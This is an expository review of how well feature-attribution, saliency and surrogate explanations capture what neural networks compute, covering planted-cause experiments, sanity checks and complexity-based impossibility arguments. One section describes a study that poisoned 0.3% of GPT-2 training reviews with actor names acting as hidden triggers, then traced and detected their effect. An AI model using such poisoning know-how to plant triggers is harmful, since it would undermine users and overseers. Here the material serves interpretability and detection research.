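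The ten-number example also shows why adversarial training helps. If an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, changing all five relevant numbers can move f by as much as 1.75, enough to turn a correct output of 1 into a wrong one. A classifier that ignores any number between −0.35 and 0.35 is safe from this attack, because the attacker can't push the four zeros out of that range or the evidence into it. The gradient of that classifier is zero for every number except the evidence. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained against attacks of this size.

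Adversarial training improves the attribution map by producing a different network, one that no longer responds to small changes in the wrong parts of the input. The attribution method stays the same, so the improvement doesn't help an engineer who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

### Labels that only the planted feature can predict

To make more certain that a network uses a planted feature, Zhou and colleagues remove the other evidence. They start with photographs of two similar bird species and randomly reassign the labels, so that the birds no longer predict them. Then they alter part of each photograph with the new label "positive", for example by adding a watermark, and leave the negative ones unchanged. A network that ignores the watermark can't be expected to get more than half the labels right, so one that gets 95% right on new photographs must be using it.

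More generally, if each label survives with probability r and flips otherwise, the original photograph supports an accuracy of at most

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

and any accuracy clearly above p* proves that the network uses the alteration. A lucky network could exceed the limit on a small test set, but the chance of this shrinks quickly as the set grows.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on random pairs of species, using five alterations: watermarks, blurring, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks were more than 95% accurate. For these, they calculated what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell within the altered region. A perfect method should put nearly all of it there. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse,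 and no method consistently came close to 100%.

The methods were better at detecting a watermark than at detecting its absence. Since only positive images have one, a clean corner is the evidence for the label "negative", and a correct map of a negative image should mark that corner. It is easy to see why methods based on masking struggle here, because covering a watermark removes it but covering a clean corner doesn't create one. (On BlockMNIST, marking a place with no evidence counted as a mistake. The difference is that the digit in the other block had already settled the label, whereas here the missing watermark is all that the network has to go on.)

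Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rises, a network must be relying more on the alteration, so the alteration's share of the attribution should rise too. SHAP showed this clearly for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations. SHAP also did better with larger watermarks than with smaller ones, which is unfortunate because people are more likely to spot the large ones without help.

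Accuracy is good evidence that these networks used the alteration, and unlike an intervention, it doesn't require choosing a replacement for the missing feature. But it only shows what a network needed over the whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues assume more than this when they expect nearly all the attribution to fall inside the altered region. A network can recognise that a region is too bright by comparing it with its surroundings. The surrounding pixels then also cause the output, even though they carry no information about the label by themselves, like the second microphone in the example of suppressor variables. This objection is weakest for watermarks, which a network can recognise by their shape, so SHAP's results on watermarks are probably the fairest test.

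The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Their network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. The network combined words using attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes and are often read as attributions. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention.

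Rationale models, in which one part of the network selects a few words and another part sees only those, were more successful. The selected words were almost all articles. The design guarantees that such a model can't use a word it has left out, which has to be established by experiment for other methods, but it doesn't guarantee that every selected word mattered. When only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, one of the two rationale models often selected articles from the other half as well.

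### Watermarks that mean nothing

In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to explain a network that recognised horses. LRP divides the network's output among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. The resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on the horse pictures. This became a famous example of an attribution method exposing a network that had learned the wrong thing. Clark and colleagues asked whether the map would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

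Besides the networks that learned from watermarks found mostly on dogs, they trained others on photographs where half the dogs and half the cats had one, and others on photographs without any. Each figure below is the percentage of dog–cat pairs that the networks ranked correctly:

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
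| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row rely strongly on the watermark, while those in the second hardly use it. If attributions reveal what a network has learned, they should score the watermark much higher in the first group than in the second.

Clark and colleagues found that the attribution scores hardly depended on whether a network had learned to associate watermarks with dogs. They tested Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, and deconvolution, an early method that passes signals backwards through the network. They divided the average score in the area where the watermark appears by the average for the whole image. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 2 with a watermark present and about 1 without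 one. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network had learned to associate watermarks with dogs or had seen them equally on both animals accounted for 2% or 3%. The highest ratios came from the networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

A filter that detects edges without using any network produced similar maps. So did the raw brightness of the image. To separate the effects of edges and brightness, Clark and colleagues reversed their colour encoding, so that bright pixels became small numbers and dark pixels large ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks did equally well, but for three of the five methods the watermark now tended to score lower than the same area without it. Edges can't explain this reversal, because they are equally strong in both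 encodings. The baseline is a likely explanation, because if it is zero, a bright watermark is far from it in one encoding and close to it in the other.

A second experiment used a stronger clue. Clark and colleagues darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures ranked 97% of pairs correctly, but only 64% when brightness no longer matched the label. Even so, for every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution given to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test image was.

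Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mostly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. Their data don't show that the scores for uninformative watermarks were false, because a network may still respond to such a feature. The networks in the last row of the table were trained on photographs without watermarks, yet they did worse when half the test photographs had one, so the watermark must have changed some of their outputs. They did even worse when it appeared mostly on dogs, as would happen if it shifted their outputs towards "cat", although these results varied considerably between training runs. A high score for the watermark would have been correct for a network that responded in this way.

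The comparison between the first two groups is more damaging. Switching the test set lowered one group's performance by 13 points and barely changed the other's, yet the two groups' scores hardly differed. The share of attribution that a feature receives is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the network relies on it. The direction of the effect might have distinguished the groups, but Clark and colleagues discarded it by taking absolute values. They also had pairs of test images that differed only in the watermark. Comparing a network's outputs within each pair would directly measure the watermark's effect on each prediction, which a ranking score for a whole test set can't do.

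### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced a kind of test that removes the cause instead of planting one. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. A random network hasn't learned to recognise dogs, so a map that still shows the dog can't be showing what the network learned in training. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels. According to Shah and colleagues, the plain gradient passed both tests, while gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation failed.

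Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of an image network and measures how similar the maps are before and after. It treats the result as a supplementary check because other researchers have since found important flaws in tests that randomise a network from the top down.

Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map that changes with the weights may still be wrong. The checks may not even be necessary, since an accurate map can fail them. Suppose a linear network reads a white digit on a black background, and we score each pixel by gradient times input. Black pixels have a value of 0, so they score 0 whatever the weights are, and the outline of the digit will still be visible in the map after we randomise the weights. Yet both maps show exactly what each pixel contributed, compared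 with black. Their similarity shows only that much of what a viewer sees in such a map comes from the image.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the idea into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the thousands of comparisons it made. The paper argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because many methods produce convincing explanations of random networks.

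The proposed remedy is to choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, then calculate T for the trained network and for B randomised copies of it. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. Besides using random weights, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers or use a copy from early in training, depending on which explanation they want to rule out.

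The worked examples concern probes, which are simple classifiers used to read information from a network's internal activity. In one example, probes were trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activity of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. A researcher who compared them only with guessing would have credited BERT's training with information about sentiment that random weights provide equally well.

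For attributions, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the measured effects of interventions. This is better than judging whether two maps look alike, because it takes into account what the network actually does. But a perfect method, whose scores always match the measured effects, would get the worst possible p-value. Its correlation would be 1 for the trained network and for all 20 random copies, so the p-value would be 21/21. The test measures whether an explanation fits the trained network better than it fits random ones. That comparison is sensible for a probe, but for an attribution the correlation itself is more useful, and the random copies matter mainly for finding out what training added.

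### Planted clues in language models

Planted-cause experiments on language models can check the network's use of a clue more easily than experiments on images, because replacing a word leaves a normal sentence. The most convincing is by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to classify film reviews, and inserted the name of one actor into a few positive reviews and the name of another into a few negative ones. These reviews made up 0.3% of the training data. They then tested the model on thousands of new reviews, each with its original name and with each of the planted names:

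| | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reviews classified correctly | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews classified correctly | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Only the name changed, so the differences show that the names affected the predictions. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review that had the wrong name.

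Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affected the output. They ran the model on a review with a neutral name, but copied in part of the internal activity that the name from the negative reviews had produced. This activity came from an early layer's response to the name and from a few attention heads, which move information between words. Copying it reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones. A misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points before they switched off the heads, and by 6 points afterward.

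With the cause established, they tested the attributions on 1,000 positive reviews. They inserted either the planted negative name or a random one into each review and checked how well the name's score distinguished the two. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients, though it needed 3,000 runs of the model for each explanation. A new method that takes its scores from the attention heads separated the names about as well as LIME and left a wider gap between their scores. It had an advantage because its designers already knew that such heads carried the effect. They warn that in other settings it might attribute the prediction to a full stop where the model had merely collected information from earlier words.

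The remaining weakness is that the detection test treats the planted name as a cause in every review. The model still classified 54% of the positive reviews correctly despite the misleading name, and the name's effect may have been tiny in some of them. A low score for the name would be right in those reviews, but the test would count it as a miss. Each review also exists with another name, so each score could be checked against how much the model's output changes when the name is swapped.

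In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested attribution methods on six language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They gave the models lists of examples in which all but one fitted two different rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number. The remaining example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed which rule was right. The models then had to apply the rule to a new case. When a model answered correctly, Ye and colleagues checked whether the attribution methods gave the deciding example the highest score.

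Erasing one example at a time and measuring the change in output generally worked best. The plain gradient often came second, and Integrated Gradients was the worst of the gradient-based methods on all six tasks. But even erasure often failed to identify the deciding example, although the task seemed impossible without that example.

Ye and colleagues found the reason by removing that example and testing one of the models again. In one task, where the rule was either to copy the letter in a certain position or to pick the odd one out, the model was still right 98% of the time when the first rule applied and 0.5% of the time when the second did. It simply assumed the first rule unless something contradicted it. The two rules were equally common, so in about half the questions the model didn't need the deciding example at all. Erasure ranked that example first in 56% of cases. On the task of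 adding or doubling letters, where the model's preference was weaker, the figure was 92%. (The pattern isn't perfect, since in another task with a fairly weak preference erasure managed only 51%.)

Erasure was probably right in most of these cases, although Ye and colleagues treat them as a limitation of the method. Anyone with no prior preference between the rules would have needed the deciding example, but the model was already biased toward one rule, so the example often had no effect on its prediction. Someone who graded the methods only by the design of the task would have marked correct attributions as errors.

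*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing scores with measured effects. It scores features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's internal activity, then switches the features off or amplifies them and records how the output changes. Scores from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated fairly well with one another (0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

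The same study used pairs of texts that differed by a known edit. The attributions identified inserted signs of sentiment with a score of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For deleted signs, the score was 0.52. Zhou and colleagues' saliency maps were also poor at detecting missing watermarks. This matters to users because a loan application, for example, may well fail because something was missing from it.

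## Why a simpler explanation cannot match the network everywhere

No attribution method in those experiments found the planted cause every time. A better method might, but *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) states that "Explanations must be wrong." The argument is that no method could succeed completely, because any explanation simple enough for a person to understand must misdescribe a complicated network somewhere.

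### Rudin's argument

For Rudin, an explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the first one does. The argument has five steps:

1. If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would give the model's output for every input, so it would equal the model.
2. People could then use the explanation and throw the original away.
3. Since people can understand the explanation, the original would have been an understandable model all along.
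4. A black box is a function too complicated for anyone to understand.
5. So no understandable explanation of a black box is completely faithful to it.

Step 3 can fail because the same function can have both a readable form and an unreadable one. Someone could train a network with a million weights to report whether an odd number of its inputs are on. Nobody could read the weights, but if the training succeeded, the rule "answer yes if the count is odd" would match the network perfectly. The argument therefore works only when the function is complicated. It also doesn't cover models that their owners keep secret, which Rudin counts as black boxes too, since a secret model may be simple.

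If an explanation agrees with a model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which cases are wrong has little reason to rely on the explanation in any particular case. Rudin concludes that such a user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion using the pigeonhole principle. They argue that an interpretation loses information because it approximates a model's reasoning, so there must be inputs where the two differ. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more possible models than short explanations, at least two models must share an explanation. If those two models behave differently, the explanation can't match both of them everywhere. But it might match one of them perfectly, so the principle proves only that some models have no perfect short explanation, and counting the possible models and short explanations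 shows how many.

### Counting the short explanations

Suppose a bank's model takes ten yes-or-no features of a loan applicant and outputs yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applicants. A model can output yes or no for each one, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models.

Now suppose that an explanation can be at most 100 bits long, which is about 14 characters of plain text. The number of different explanations is

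1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰¹ − 1

Once we fix how to read explanations, each one can specify at most one model. The share of models with a perfect explanation of at most 100 bits is therefore less than 2¹⁰¹/2¹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10²⁷⁸. Even if we allow 1,000 bits, the share is still below one in 8 million, although 1,024 bits would be enough to list the model's answer for every applicant.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) shows that for most functions, no simpler explanation is right about even most applicants, which might have been enough to make it useful. A fixed explanation and a randomly chosen model agree on about half the applicants, and the chance that they agree on three quarters or more is at most e⁻¹²⁸, or about 10⁻⁵⁶. There are about 10³⁰ explanations of up to 100 bits, so the chance that any of them agrees with the model on at least three quarters of the applicants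 is less than one in 10²⁵.

Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers, but it can't hold at that length. About 600 bits are enough to list the answers for 599 applicants and record which answer is more common among the other 425. Guessing the more common answer for those 425 would be wrong for at most 212 of the 1,024 applicants, or 21%. The instructions for reading the list add a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when there are more features. Rao's proof holds up to about 18% of the table's length, well above the 100 bits in the example.

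The bigger problem is that a bank doesn't choose its model at random. Almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ models treat similar applicants in unrelated ways, so no bank would want one. To apply the argument to a particular network, we need a measure of how complicated it is.

### The complexity gap

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits could print them. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

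No program can compute K(f) for every f, but the size of the file that stores a network, plus the code that runs it, is an upper bound, because together they describe what the network computes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the number of parameters times the bits per parameter as an example of a description length. A network with 25 million 32-bit weights therefore has a description of 800 million bits plus the length of the code, and a much shorter description may exist.

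Rao's complexity gap theorem is that an explanation g with a lower complexity than the network f must differ from f on at least one input. The proof is short:

- Suppose that g and f have the same output for every input. Then they are the same function.
- The shortest program for g therefore also computes f.
- So K(f) is at most K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g has the lower complexity.

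This is Rudin's argument with a precise definition of "simpler". It applies to one particular network and covers every explanation that gives an output for each input, whether a formula, a decision tree or a page of prose that a program could interpret.

The theorem concerns the worst-case error, which is the largest difference between f and g over all inputs. If the outputs are yes or no, a single disagreement makes this error as large as possible. If the outputs are numbers, the worst-case error can be too small to matter. Suppose a network computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ and then adds an amount between 0 and 0.001 that follows no pattern. Its complexity may be enormous, and the formula without the added amount may be wrong for almost every input, but never by more than 0.001.

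For average error, the theorem also requires that every input has some chance of occurring. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,024 kinds of applicant ever come to the bank, and that the model approves those with savings and rejects the rest. Its decisions for the other 1,004 kinds follow no pattern, so the model has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Yet the rule "approve applicants who have savings" has an average error of zero, because it is wrong only about kinds of applicant that never come. Rao argues that the average error must be positive even in cases like this, since a short description that is right about the real applicants could be corrected for the missing ones. But the corrections alone would take about 1,000 bits.

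### When a small error is acceptable

Most people who ask for an explanation would accept an error of 0.1. Whether a short explanation can stay within that error depends on the function and the number of features.

Rao considers functions whose output changes gradually. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. One way to describe such a function to within 0.1 is to divide the input space into equal cubes and record one output for each. This method needs 8 × 8 = 64 squares for two features and 16¹⁰ cubes, about a trillion, for ten.

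Many gradual functions have much shorter descriptions, such as a linear formula. Rao also states a lower limit on the error of short explanations for every gradual function, but this limit is false for a function that always outputs 0. The hardest gradual functions, however, do need very long explanations. For example, the space of ten features can be divided into 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cubes, each with a cone of height 0.125 in the middle that points either up or down. Two functions that differ in even one cone are 0.25 apart at its tip, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ such functions, each of which needs its own explanation, and most of those explanations must be about a million bits long.

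Accepting small errors therefore doesn't refute the counting argument, but it makes the argument depend on whether the network's function is more like a linear formula or a million unrelated cones.

### The objection that trained networks are compressible

A defender of short explanations can reply that training produces regular functions. Some large networks certainly have short descriptions. For example, the rules of a board game, the training program and the random seed completely specify a network that learned the game only by playing against itself, and they might take up a tiny fraction of the storage its weights need.

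That description is perfectly faithful, but it would be useless to someone who asked why the network made a certain move, because they would have to repeat the training to learn anything from it. Low complexity is therefore not enough to make a network understandable. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits the length of an explanation into the length needed to describe the model's structure, which depends only on the model, and the length needed to interpret its components, which depends on the reader.

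In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) assume only that an explanation is unreadable if it is too long, so they don't have to define readability. A network's program and weights are always a completely faithful explanation. But a person reading at average speed, without stopping to sleep, could read only about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with 7 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, so reading it would take 14 years.

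To find out whether a shorter explanation could exist, they look at the task instead of the weights. Let x be a question and y the right answer. The network gives y a probability of Q(y | x), and the inverse of that probability is its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts. Let ℓ be the length in bits of an explanation of how the network responds to x. Let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces the answer from the question. Suzuki and Wang prove that

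−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the network, the question or the answer. The same inequality holds for averages over all questions and answers.

The explanation has to be completely faithful, which means that a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible answer to any desired precision. Anyone with such an explanation can build a code that gives likelier answers shorter codewords, so that the right answer takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword form a program that produces the answer y from the question x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x). The term with ℓ + 1 counts the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the codeword begins.

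For example, suppose that the shortest program that produces the right answer when given the question is 1,000 bits long, and that the network gives this answer a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. (That is high for a long text, because the probabilities of hundreds of words are multiplied together.) Ignoring the constant, the explanation must be at least 781 bits long.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold at once:

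- The environment is complex, so that right answers are hard to produce from the questions.
- The network performs well.
- The explanation is short enough to read.
- The explanation is completely faithful.

They recommend giving up complete faithfulness, because most users can't change the environment and don't want a worse network or an unreadable explanation.

### How much the inequality proves

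Anyone can calculate a network's predictions from a completely faithful explanation of it, so the explanation can be short only if a short program could do the network's job equally well. Suzuki and Wang grant that if such a program exists, C(y | x) is small and their inequality does not rule out a short faithful explanation. They doubt that one exists for tasks like writing, because programs wrote poorly before large language models. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can confirm it by calculation, since C(y | x) can't be computed in general.

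The compressibility objection therefore still stands, but in a weaker form. Its defenders have to claim that a program short enough for a person to read could match a large network at writing, translating or recognising dogs, not just that trained networks might be compressible. People have tried for decades to write such programs by hand, and their failure is evidence against this claim, although it doesn't refute it.

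Randomness alone doesn't make a long explanation necessary. A record of 1,000 coin tosses usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the best possible predictor gives each record a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which accounts for all 1,000 bits. "Toss a fair coin 1,000 times" explains that predictor completely. The inequality requires a long explanation only when answers are complex but predictable. Suzuki and Wang's extreme case is a task whose right answer is always the same patternless string. A network that reliably produces the string must contain it in some form, and so must any faithful explanation.

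For an image classifier, the bound on a single prediction is very weak. With 1,000 possible labels, a program needs only about 10 bits to specify the right one, so the inequality can't require more than about 10 bits of explanation. The list "dog 0.67, cat 0.24, boat 0.09", with enough decimal places, would count as a completely faithful explanation of one prediction because it gives all the network's outputs for that photograph, even though it contains no information about what caused them. One can get a useful bound by treating a million photographs as a single input and their million labels as a single output, which can have a complexity of up to 10 million bits.

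The proof covers only complete faithfulness, and Suzuki and Wang leave approximate explanations to future work. But their inequality also limits approximate explanations, because each one is a complete explanation of itself. If a 300-bit surrogate replaces the 781-bit explanation in the example, the inequality implies that the surrogate can give the right answer a probability of at most about 2⁻⁶⁸³, while the network gave it 2⁻²⁰⁰. In a complex environment, then, a short surrogate of a good network must predict much worse than the network does. The inequality also ignores running time, so an explanation could satisfy it and still take centuries to work through.

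### How many errors, and where

Rudin's worry about trust depends on how often an explanation is wrong. The complexity gap theorem guarantees only that there is at least one error, but for small problems, a large gap in complexity implies many more. If a bank's model differs from a simple rule for only a few applicants, the rule plus a list of exceptions is a short description of the model, so the gap must be small. If the gap is 500 bits, the list must include roughly 100 of the 1,024 applicants, or one in ten.

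Photographs are different because a single exception can take so many bits to describe. Specifying one arbitrary 224 × 224 colour picture takes about 1.2 million bits, so a list of about 660 random pictures takes about 800 million bits, the same as 25 million 32-bit weights. A function could therefore be as complex as a network with that many weights and still agree with a one-line rule on every picture except those 660. There are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of this size, almost all of which look like noise.

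Real networks surely don't differ from simple rules so neatly. They could just as well disagree with a surrogate on every photograph that anyone cares about. The theorem is consistent with both cases, so the error rate has to be measured experimentally on relevant inputs.

Rao argues from the theorem that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. The proof requires the error to stop being negligible as networks become more complex, but the lower limit it uses is the smallest possible change to a single output, which doesn't grow with complexity. The theorem does rule out a law requiring full explainability with no error. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which Rao discusses, requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output, and that needn't mean matching the system on every input. Rao's proposal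 that a rule should specify the relevant inputs, the largest acceptable error and the permitted types of explanation for each purpose is more workable.

### Partial statements and false ones

All of these theorems assume that an explanation gives an output for every input. Such an explanation is false wherever it disagrees with the network. But a statement about a network can also leave the output unspecified for most inputs.

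One way to see the difference is to ask which models fit a statement, much as Günther and colleagues did when they defined informative explanations. A statement is true if the actual model is among those that fit, and complete if no other model fits. Here are three statements about the bank's model and one applicant who has all ten features:

| Statement | Answers that it fixes | Models that fit |
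| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer for this applicant | 1 | 2¹⁰²³ |
| That answer, and the answer after removing each feature on its own | 11 | 2¹⁰¹³ |
| A rule that gives the model's answer for every applicant | 1,024 | 1 |

The pigeonhole argument shows that short statements can't all be complete, because there are too few of them to single out every model, but it doesn't show that any of them is false. The masking attribution in the second row can be exactly right about a model of any complexity. "Explanations must be wrong" therefore follows only if the explanation is presented as covering every input. Otherwise, the argument proves only that the explanation leaves something out.

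An input gradient is partial in the same way. For a photograph, it consists of 150,528 numbers, or about 5 million bits at 32 bits each, while the weights of the network in the earlier example take up 800 million bits. The gradient leaves out how the network responds to other inputs, but every derivative in it can still be exactly right.

A partial statement about a model can become false when someone generalizes it. Suppose the masking attribution shows that removing an applicant's savings changes the answer to no. A bank employee might conclude that the model rejects everyone without savings, but that conclusion covers 512 kinds of applicant, and the attribution tested only one of them.

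Leaving things out can also make a true explanation useless. Rudin shows a photograph for which the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Each map might correctly mark the pixels that affect its label's score. But a user couldn't learn from comparing them why the network preferred one label, and a user who saw only the map for the right label might be wrongly reassured.

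### Explanations for a neighbourhood

An explanation can also cover the neighbourhood of an input, which is more than one input but less than the whole input space. Rao proves that the best explanation of a given length for a neighbourhood has a worst-case error no larger than that of the best explanation of the same length for the whole input space. This is because the global explanation can also be used within the neighbourhood, and a local one may have a smaller error there.

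Rao also argues that local explanations can be very short. If the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and an error of 0.1 is acceptable, the output changes by at most 0.1 within a distance of 0.05. The statement "the output is about 0.8" is then accurate throughout that neighbourhood, however many features there are. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof divides the space into small regions and gives each its own value, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those values, so the result holds only where the function barely changes.

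The explanation in this proof is short and accurate, but it doesn't refer to any feature, so an applicant couldn't use it to learn whether income or savings mattered. The gradient does provide that information for small changes. Rao's result therefore makes it plausible that local explanations can avoid the limits on global ones, as the gradient does, but it doesn't show that any attribution method succeeds.

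Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find counterexamples to the claim that a method is faithful everywhere, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of the inputs. A method might be faithful enough to explain a model that judges film reviews but not one that answers questions.

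### Matching the outputs with the wrong features

Rudin also argues that an explanation can be wrong even when it matches the model's outputs. A surrogate can imitate a model almost perfectly while relying on different features.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that courts and parole boards in the United States use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain the scores. This model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that most models of this kind use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation could depend on race to compensate for its errors in modelling age.

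A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to everyone aged 20 and a score of 0 to everyone aged 30 or 40, and reads nothing but age. In the data, people in group A are either 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. Now fit a linear formula to the scores:

score = 0.5 · (1 if the person is in group A, otherwise 0) − 0.05 · (age − 30)

| Person | Model's score | Formula's score |
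| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, aged 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Group A, aged 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, aged 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, aged 20 (not in the data) | 1 | 0.5 |

The formula matches the model for every person in the data, but it gives a large weight to group membership, which the model does not use. If we intervene by changing a 20-year-old's group from A to B, the formula's score falls to 0.5 while the model's stays at 1.

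Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS ignores race, but the example doesn't prove it, and outsiders can't test this by intervention while the model is secret. The example does show that ProPublica's evidence was the wrong kind to establish which features COMPAS uses. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The formula could match the model on the data and still make this mistake because nobody in the data was both 20 and in group B. If it had matched the model for every combination of age and group, including those that never occur, it would have been the same function and could not have depended on the group. Perfect agreement everywhere would therefore have been enough to show which inputs affect the output, but Rudin's first argument rules out such agreement for a short explanation of a complicated function.

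An explanation that matched the network's output everywhere would still not show how the network computes that output. "The output is the larger input" completely explains what the two small ReLU networks for max(x₁, x₂) do on inputs of zero or more, but it can't distinguish them, even though they are wired differently. Suzuki and Wang point out that their inequality can also cover the computation if we count the values of the network's internal units as part of its output. An explanation would then have to reproduce those values too. For these two small networks, that takes only one more line listing what each hidden unit computes, but for a large network the explanation could be far longer than a description of the outputs alone.

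## Whether an inexact explanation can still give understanding

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that inaccuracy doesn't disqualify surrogate models such as LIME's as explanations, because they can serve as idealizations. Philosophers of science use this term for deliberate falsehoods that help people understand something. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is false of every real gas because it treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. Learning it still helps someone understand why a balloon expands as it rises.

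### The rationalization objection

Fleisher is answering critics who think that a surrogate merely rationalizes a network's decision, as people sometimes invent respectable motives for what they have already done. Babic and colleagues, writing about health care in 2021, called the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher sets out the objection as an argument:

1. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the network.
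2. It sometimes gives a different answer from the network.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So surrogates don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but disputes the third. He accepts the second for much the same reason as Rudin, who argues that a readable model that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary. On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they grasp information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, and it may have exceptions. Understanding also comes in degrees. A climate scientist understands better than a newspaper reader why wildfires have become more frequent, but the reader can still understand it to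 some extent.

Scientific models with both faults can provide this kind of understanding. Vampire bats that have fed regurgitate blood for bats that found nothing, which is puzzling if evolution favours selfishness. Biologists explain this with a game that two players repeat many times, in which sharing benefits a bat because the favour is returned when it finds no food. The model falsely assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually, but without these assumptions it would be harder to separate the effect of returned favours from everything else that affects a bat's survival.

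### LIME as an idealized model

Fleisher names three signs that a falsehood in an otherwise successful model is an idealization and not just a mistake, and finds all three in LIME. The first is simplification, since anyone could work out LIME's linear formula with pen and paper. The second is flagging, which means showing what can be ignored. The gas law does this by setting the attraction between molecules to zero, and LIME does something similar by greying out the patches of a photograph that its formula leaves out. The third is focus. The bat model leaves out things that affect survival in order to isolate one pattern, and LIME leaves out the effects of large changes because a loan applicant can more easily make small ones.

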